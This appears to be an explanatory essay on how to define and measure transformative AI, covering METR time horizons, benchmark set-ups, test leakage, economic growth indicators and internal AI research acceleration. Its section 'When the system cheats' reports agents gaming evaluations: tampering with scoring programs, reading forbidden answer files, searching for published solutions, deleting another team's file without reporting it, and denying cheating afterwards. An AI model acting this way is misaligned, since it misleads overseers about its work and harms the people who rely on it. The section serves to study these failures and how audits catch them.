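METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares them with people by the length of the tasks the systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. Its original 170 tasks range from 1 second to 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes about 3 seconds, and rewriting a trading program so that it runs much faster takes 8 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts,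 but the researchers estimated it for 21 tasks. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each AI. If *t* is the length of a task, the AI's probability of success is

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The fit finds the two unknowns, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other unknown, *β*, says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two count as much as the step from one minute to two. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

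*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work, and the horizon shrinks quickly when the standard rises. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a drop by a factor of about 5.5 (figures quoted in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*).

Those two figures determine the whole curve. For *p* to be 0.8, (25/137)^*β* must equal 0.25, which gives a *β* of about 0.81. The curve then puts the 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. The 99% figure is unreliable because, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, measuring it would take many more very short tasks than METR has. The drop may be steeper for newer models. Huxiu gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for a 2026 model, a factor of about ten.

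At its 50% time horizon, an AI succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart would find GPT-5 quite reliable on the first. The horizon is measured in the time an expert needs, not in how long an AI can run unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

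### From one hour to 27

The longest 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019.

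The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fast growth limits how much this matters for a definition. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the November rate the error would shift the date on which AI crosses a threshold by a little over four months. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% would delay the date by about two and a half doublings on GPT-5's figures, or nearly nine months. Errors of this size are tolerable in a forecast but could decide a bet that closes at the end of the year. If growth slowed to its old pace, all these delays would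 roughly double.

The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A threshold between 2 and 30 minutes would be a poor choice, since a small improvement could carry a system across that whole range.

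The human hours are those of people who are new to the code. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An AI that can do five hours of a contractor's work might therefore manage only 17 minutes to an hour of a maintainer's. Anyone who uses "a day of human work" in a definition has to specify how well the worker knows the code.

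A definition based on time horizons also has to specify the kind of work it covers. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in those areas but horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

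AI seems worse at work that requires judgment than at work a program can grade. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two led its index of AI capabilities. A rule based on the time horizon alone could therefore give a false alarm about AI replacing office workers.

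Still, of the three proposals, METR's comes closest to what an outside observer needs. It gives a number with a published method, and METR has kept producing it. But METR doesn't promise to test every model. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, so a contract that relies on METR's figures should specify what happens if METR doesn't publish one for a given model.

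### Putting old tests to a new model

A week after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society compared the model against tests that researchers have proposed over more than 70 years. These include Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, the Robot Student Test, Nilsson's Employment Test and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage. AGI Society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

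Many entries could not have settled the matter anyway, because nobody had run the test on Astra. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Older results may be a good guide, but they can't resolve a rule that requires Astra itself to pass. Tests also fall out of favour once machines pass them. Morris and colleagues note that language models already pass some versions of Turing's test, and take this as a sign of how easily people are fooled.

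OpenAI itself reported most of Astra's scores on recent benchmarks. Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who wanted to argue that Astra was or wasn't AGI could pick whichever score suited them, which is a good reason to choose the test before the results come in.

### One model, two scores

Even on a single test, a model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, tests a system on small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that kept the model's reasoning between requests.

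In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The alternative set-up used OpenAI's software features to preserve Astra's earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the settings match.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
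| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

There is a reasonable case for each column. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so taking that memory away from a machine seems an odd way to compare the two. OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first in the standard set-up. But a common set-up lets testers compare models from different companies. Testers also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve from one move to the next.

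A contract that paid out at "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have done so in September 2026 under one set-up but not the other. It would still be in dispute in December, when, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% but again only with the provider's features. To avoid this, the rule can specify the set-up, the effort setting and a spending limit. However, a fixed set-up ages and may come to understate models that rely on newer features. Accepting the best score from any set-up avoids this understatement but rewards developers for building software around the test. The rule should also specify which version of a score counts, since *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five metrics were revised after the launch.

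The benchmark's name adds to the confusion. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is good evidence of efficiency in these games but little evidence of other skills. Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

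### When a test runs out

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. When its hardest section, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the tier as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

A saturated test can still show that a system has passed a stated mark, such as the 90% score in a bet made in 2025. But it can't show whether a model that scores 98% can barely solve the problems or could solve far harder ones, so it can't verify a higher level of ability.

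A wide margin of error is the first sign that a time-horizon measure is saturating. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A trigger set at 40 hours would fall inside that interval. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

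The remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in November, but someone has to time people on them. Having three people complete each of ten 100-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours of skilled work, more than all the timed attempts behind the original 170 tasks. Testers can save money by guessing how long the tasks would take people, but then the result depends partly on their guesses.

Changing a test's tasks also interrupts the record of results. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had one, partly because some of the others were no longer available (METR, 2026). The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. Even so, anyone who writes a rule for 2030 should assume that the test will have changed by then, and say whether results from a successor test count.

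### Questions that leak

Mitchell's warning about exams applies to any test whose questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a kind of problem, and 30% of the test questions have leaked. If it gets every leaked question right, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. Testers can detect the leak by writing new questions of the same difficulty, on which the model scores only 60%.

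Some models can also look up the answers during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on tasks from a public cybersecurity benchmark and found that some searched the internet for published solutions.

Testers can keep their questions secret. Gray Swan, an AI security company, does this with its safety tests, and when METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that retain no data. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair, the marking is right or the test covers what its name suggests, so they have to trust the tester. The questions are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send them there.

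A compromise is to publish each batch of questions after use and write a new one for the next test. Outsiders can then check old results, and leaked answers don't help with new questions. But someone has to pay for each new batch and show that it is as hard as the last, because higher scores on a batch that is accidentally 5% easier would look like progress.

### When an average hides a zero

GPT-5's 57% included a zero for memory storage. Because the ten domains are weighted equally, a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learned. Despite its higher total, that system would be less useful for many jobs than one that scored 80%, with eight out of ten points in every domain.

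Publishing the score for every domain, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, fixes this with almost no extra work. But a trigger must be either met or not met, so someone must still decide how the scores determine the result. One way is to require a minimum score in every domain, such as seven out of ten. GPT-5 would then have failed in six domains, whatever its average.

Because tests are noisy, a minimum, which requires a system to pass every test, makes it more likely that a qualified system will fail. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Allowing a second attempt at any failed test raises that to about 98%, but it also makes an unqualified system more likely to pass by luck. A minimum also fails a system for weakness in a single domain, even an irrelevant one. For example, an AI that can't keep time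 to music could still replace most accountants. The rule's writer should therefore drop any domain whose failure wouldn't matter.

### When the system cheats

AI agents sometimes get a good mark without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them or reading the answer from a file they were not supposed to open. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes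 a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

An observer can't correct an ability score by subtracting these rates, because they depend on the scenarios. A model that behaves well when it clears disk space may behave worse on a hard test. Kouremetis measured the effect on an ability test directly by auditing 1,518 records of what the models did. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. At that rate, a system that seems to reach METR's 50% mark would succeed without cheating about 31% of the time.

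Telling the models not to cheat is easy, and in Kouremetis's study the strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings than without them. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated cannot replace an audit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

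The more dependable remedy is to read the records and rescore the runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating, and several people then review each suspicious run. Partly because of these checks, a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The reviewers have to judge whether a run is a clever solution or a cheat. Two honest reviewers could disagree about that, and outsiders who see only the final score can't tell how strict the reviewers were. A definition that relies on such a test should therefore accept only scores from a tester who audits the runs and publishes how many passes the audit removed.

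## Choosing what to measure: the economy

An AI can get a high score on a test by cheating, but a firm that uses an AI to do its accounts will eventually find out whether they are right. If AI does enough useful work for enough firms, the results should appear in published government statistics on output, wages and productivity. Definitions by effect rely on this, so each must specify a statistic and how much it has to change. The best-known definitions leave at least one of these unspecified.

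### From the industrial revolution to half of all wages

The usual definition of transformative AI compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An outsider could look up output per person or life expectancy, but the definition includes neither. It also doesn't specify how much or how fast they must change, and the industrial revolution itself took about a century in Britain.

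Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a lot to judgment and added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in several ways. The easiest to check requires AI to be able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than 50% of the world's wages in 2016. It must do them unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people.

Using wages from a fixed year is a good idea. If AI makes bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping drops out of the current wage bill, leaving only pay for work that AI can't yet do. If the rule used current wages, AI could keep taking over jobs without ever reaching half of the wage bill.

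To apply the rule, an outsider would need the world's 2016 wages broken down by task. Many governments publish wages by occupation, but employers don't pay by the task, so someone has to divide each occupation's wages among its tasks. These data would show only how much each task counts, so the outsider would also need tests of which tasks AI can do.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the comparison with the industrial revolution unclear and proposed three levels of change. Narrowly transformative AI changes one sector, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. All three require the change to be "practically irreversible", so that no motivated group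 could undo it.

For the middle grade, they suggest looking for a pervasive rise in productivity. They don't say how much productivity must rise or in how many industries, though an outsider can look up the figures for each industry. No statistic exists for irreversibility. They also count any AI with the *potential* to cause such change, so a surveillance system might qualify before any government had bought it.

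In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. In 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences, asking when AI could feasibly do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do, and received 164 complete responses. The median responses gave an even chance that AI could do 50% of these tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% therefore made the median date 40 years later.

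The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018. Data on actual use can't confirm or refute that estimate. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that seven years later, generative AI was involved in only 5.7% of work hours, mostly to help with particular tasks. A forecaster who adopts the 50% bar has to choose whether it refers to replacement that is feasible or replacement that has happened.

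An outsider who wanted to measure the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter would start from a table of occupations with the number of workers and their pay. The answer depends on whether "most" is counted by workers or by wages. Suppose 70 out of 100 workers do manual jobs for $30,000 a year and the other 30 do desk jobs for $100,000. An AI that outperforms all the desk workers but none of the manual workers outperforms 30% of the workers, who earn 59% of the wages.

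The charter doesn't specify whether outperforming means doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. Many firms would replace a worker with an AI that is slightly worse but far cheaper, and this wouldn't count under the charter if the standard is quality. A profit figure, such as the $100 billion test that OpenAI reportedly agreed with Microsoft, is easier to look up but measures only one company's income.

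*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring AI to do every economically valuable task better than humans. It quotes Karnofsky's definition as if it were equivalent, but his detailed version would be met by AI that can do tasks accounting for half of wages.

### Nordhaus's search for acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs in existing data that growth is about to take off. He dates the singularity to when economic growth crosses 20% a year.

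His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and the like. Output grows at the rate

*g*(*Y*) = *α* × [*g*(*A*) + *g*(*K*)] + (1 − *α*) × *g*(*L*),

where *α* is capital's share of income, *K* the amount of capital, *A* its productivity and *L* labour. What happens to *α* depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap one input for the other. If it is above 1, capital takes a growing share and the slow growth of labour matters less and less. Because information capital also helps to produce more information capital, growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, computers become a shrinking part of the economy however good they get, and labour sets the pace.

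In an example with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% around when capital's share passes 80%. Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to US data.

| Sign of a coming singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
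| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had dipped | Weakly positive |
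| Hidden gains from computing that appear in other industries | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends and found that capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century. He also found, across 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, that people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. This slows total growth, though only by about 0.1% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

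Anyone can rerun these tests on public data, which makes them far better than a horizon of prediction. The dates are less trustworthy because Nordhaus drew straight lines through quantities that speed up in his own model. If the model is right, those dates are too late. A commenter on the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the method also relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about technology.

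The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. It keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. The lab dropped two others because regular estimates are hard to get, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because observers could read the same movement as evidence for or against a singularity. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise before a singularity, while the lab thinks it would eventually fall as each unit of capital produced more.

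The tracker has 12 indicators, including additions such as interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence". Output growth and productivity growth were among the neutral indicators.

Even a "strong" rating is a modest claim. The lab simulates the probable range of each indicator had it stayed near its 2010 level, and calls a value strong if it lies at or above the 95th percentile. With 12 independent indicators and no transformation, the chance of at least one strong rating would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which the lab describes as continuing their historical upward trend. An indicator can therefore receive the highest rating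 by continuing a steady trend that began long before modern AI.

People can also read the productivity figures very differently. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that a Stanford expert saw a liftoff in a year when productivity growth had doubled. In July the tracker showed no break from recent levels. A single year of high growth is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, so a rule has to specify how many such years it requires.

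### Why 30%

Writers on explosive growth usually set a higher threshold than Nordhaus did. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as gross world product, the output of the whole world, growing by more than 30% a year. That is ten times the average since 1900, according to Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* traces the figure to the industrial revolution, which raised typical growth from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would make it 30%. The threshold therefore expresses Karnofsky's comparison as a growth rate.

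Growiec and Prettner reach a similar range from theory. They argue that once machines can do all essential work, output could grow nearly as fast as the stock of computing power, which they say has historically grown 20–30% a year.

A threshold of 30% annual growth would give few false alarms, since no large economy has sustained anything close to it, but it could easily miss transformative AI. The research organisation RAND modelled one world in which AI agents can completely replace human workers and another in which AI only assists them. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the first, which RAND treats as an upper bound on the gains. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2.5% would therefore grow by about 6%, a fifth of the threshold, even with AI that could do every worker's job.

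*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects forecasts that differ even more. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects growth of 30% or more by the end of the decade, while Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 7% to world output over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case no threshold based on output would ever be reached.

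Lowering the threshold to 6% would include RAND's case, but it could also include 2021, when world output grew by about 6% as economies reopened after the pandemic. Measuring a single country can also produce false alarms. Ireland's output rose by about 25% in 2015, above Nordhaus's threshold, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property there. Requiring growth to last several years would exclude both episodes, but observers would have to wait longer to confirm a real event.

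### How long confirmation takes

Output figures take a long time to confirm a jump in growth. At a growth rate of *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. Suppose that world growth jumps from 3% to 30% on 1 January 2030 and stays there. Calendar-year figures compare average output in 2030 with average output in 2029. Because output starts 2030 at its old level and climbs gradually, the 2030 average is only 16% higher. Measured annual growth first reaches 30% in 2031.

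Then statisticians have to collect the data. If they publish a first estimate of world output four months after the end of the year and a revised estimate a year after that, the observer sees 30% in April 2032 and can confirm it in April 2033. Quarterly figures come out sooner. The United States publishes its first estimate about a month after each quarter ends, and if every country did the same, the delays would be as follows.

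| Rule: growth of 30% | Months from start to announcement | Rise in output by then |
|---|---|---|
| Over one quarter, at an annual rate | 7 | 17% |
| Over the same quarter a year earlier | 16 | 42% |
| Over a calendar year, first estimate | 28 | 84% |
| Over a calendar year, revised estimate | 40 | 140% |

The quickest rule is also the most likely to give a false positive. US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020 because businesses were reopening. But the first calendar-year estimate takes 28 months, and METR's time horizons would double nearly eight times in that period if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

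These figures assume a sudden jump. If growth instead climbed steadily from 3% to 30% over ten years, output would be 4.5 times its starting level by the time growth crossed the threshold. Someone settling a bet can wait that long, but a regulator who did so would be acting after most of the change had happened.

### What output leaves out

Output statistics count what people pay for, so they omit much of the value of free or cheaper goods. Free algebra lessons from an AI tutor add nothing to measured output, though the same lessons from a paid human tutor would. The statistics omit less when a business uses the AI. If a carmaker gets cheaper design work, the gain should appear in carmaking productivity even if nobody measures the design work properly. Nordhaus used this point to look for hidden gains outside computing and found no broad acceleration. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans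 to add an indicator of gains that standard accounts omit.

Even with perfect price data, economic growth could fail to reflect AI progress. If AI services make up 5% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, they add 2.5 percentage points to total growth. If people then spend a smaller share of their income on these services as prices fall, that contribution shrinks while the AI keeps improving. An AI with superhuman abilities could therefore exist for a long time in an economy that grows by 5% a year.

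An observer who sees faster growth must still decide whether AI caused it. Building a data centre counts as output even if nobody finds a use for the AI inside. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. A rule that requires growth "caused by AI" needs an estimate of how the economy would have grown without it, and economists could easily disagree about that estimate in good faith. A rule with a 30% growth threshold can leave out the cause, because little besides AI could sustain such growth for long, but a rule with a 6% threshold must include it.

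Slow adoption also makes AI's economic effects lag behind its abilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The Economist cites a finding that only about 13% of working-age adults use generative AI every day. A definition based on effects would date the event to when firms had reorganised their work around AI, perhaps years after AI became able to do that work.

Economic statistics may be getting worse. The Gulf Times opinion article *Measuring AI's economic impact* describes many statistical agencies as in disarray, especially in the United States. It compares today's observers to the Victorians, who learned more about the effects of steam power from Dickens than from official figures.

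Defenders of economic measures can reply that economic effects are much harder to fake than test scores. A developer can inflate a test score by training a model on leaked questions or choosing a favourable set-up. Faking a year of 30% growth would require false accounts from thousands of firms, and tax receipts and electricity use that matched those accounts. Growth on that scale would also show that AI works outside the laboratory, for customers who could have spent their money on something else.

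This reply seems right about false alarms, at least for world output. It is weaker against suppression, because a company that wants to avoid a trigger can keep its best system for internal use, where the effects on national output may be too small to notice.

### Interest rates, wages and paid work

Bond prices change every day and nobody revises them later. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab credits the formal version of this argument to Chow and colleagues (2025), that is, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish. In the simplest textbook form, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

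*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth that everyone knew would be 30% gives 31%.

Investors are never that certain. For a ten-year bond, the formula becomes

e^(−10*r*) = e^(−10*ρ*) × the average of e^(−10*γg*) over the possible growth rates.

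If investors see a 10% chance of 30% economic growth and otherwise expect 2%, the interest rate rises only from 3% to about 4%. If they see a 50% chance, it rises to about 9%. A 10% chance that everyone will die before a bond matures also raises the rate to about 4%, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. An observer therefore can't tell from interest rates alone whether investors expect abundance or extinction. Government borrowing unrelated to AI could also raise the rate by a percentage point.

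The tracker follows the yield on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated it neutral in June 2026 and raised the rating to mild in July, with yields high but not decisively outside their historical range. The mild rating is weak evidence about what investors expect, and it is no evidence that the event has happened.

Investment spending also reveals expectations. Wachter and Wachter infer that the technology firms' spending makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. They add that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Since the firms are taking that risk, they probably do expect a boom, but they could be wrong.

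Labour's share of income measures the event more directly. If machines did nearly all the work, it would approach zero, with nearly all income going to capital. But labour's share has been falling since 2000, well before modern AI, and Nordhaus warned that part of the fall might come from housing or measurement errors. A drop of five points in a single year would be much stronger evidence, since a drop that size would normally take a decade at the pace Nordhaus measured.

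Tests of AI on paid work produce results sooner than any of the official statistics. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which has 240 complete freelance projects and measures how often a client would accept the AI's work. The best agent's work was acceptable on 2.5% of the projects.

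AI has improved a great deal since then, but the gap is still instructive because the tasks differ. GDPval supplies the brief and the files, and most of its tasks require a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects are often longer and include animation, architecture and game design, where one broken file can spoil the whole job.

Such tests could supply the part of Karnofsky's definition that wage data leave out. One would multiply each occupation's share of 2016 wages by the share of its tasks that AI can do, and add up the results. If desk work earned 40% of wages and AI can do no other work, a GDPval score of 50% for desk work would mean that AI can do the work that earned 20% of wages, while the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% would reduce that to 1%.

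## Choosing what to measure: what happens inside AI companies

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test models that outsiders can use. An intelligence explosion would probably start with unreleased models, because a company that wants AI to improve AI can use its best system for research long before selling it.

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a rare look at three models the company had not released, publishing figures for them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The best internal model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

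The time that gap represents depends on the pace of research. The internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so at that pace the 6.9-point gap is about two months of progress. Anthropic's Sonnet models took eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, to gain the same 10.5 points. At that slower pace, the gap would be more than five months of progress.

When research speeds up, a fixed delay between internal use and public release hides more progress. If a company releases each model three months after its staff start using it, outsiders are normally three months of progress behind. If research becomes ten times faster, they are 30 months of ordinary progress behind, and a definition based on public products does not reveal the larger gap. If the company stops releasing its best models, such a definition may never be met.

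Public products can also hide an acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic's released models are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this pattern doesn't hold when internal models are included. Even a test of the right model can mislead, because a company can run it with far more computing power than its customers can afford.

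### Months of progress per month

One way to express research speed is a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary progress that a company makes in a calendar month:

*m* = (months the progress would have taken at the ordinary pace) / (months it took).

Anthropic took eight months to gain 10.5 points in 2024–25 and about three months in 2026, which makes *m* about 2.7. This estimate is crude because it compares released models with internal ones and uses only the endpoints. Ten points near 180 may also represent a different amount of progress from ten points near 130. A definition that uses a multiplier therefore has to specify a unit of progress and an ordinary pace. If the definition is about AI improving AI, it also has to separate AI's contribution from other causes, because *m* also rises when a company buys more chips.

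*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful estimate that METR made after Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer an AI-driven multiplier of 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

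Outsiders can't repeat METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The main public evidence is the internal index, but a set of notes titled *Epoch AI* explains that most of its benchmarks are also internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public index. METR kept the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

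### Milestones that depend on a hypothetical choice

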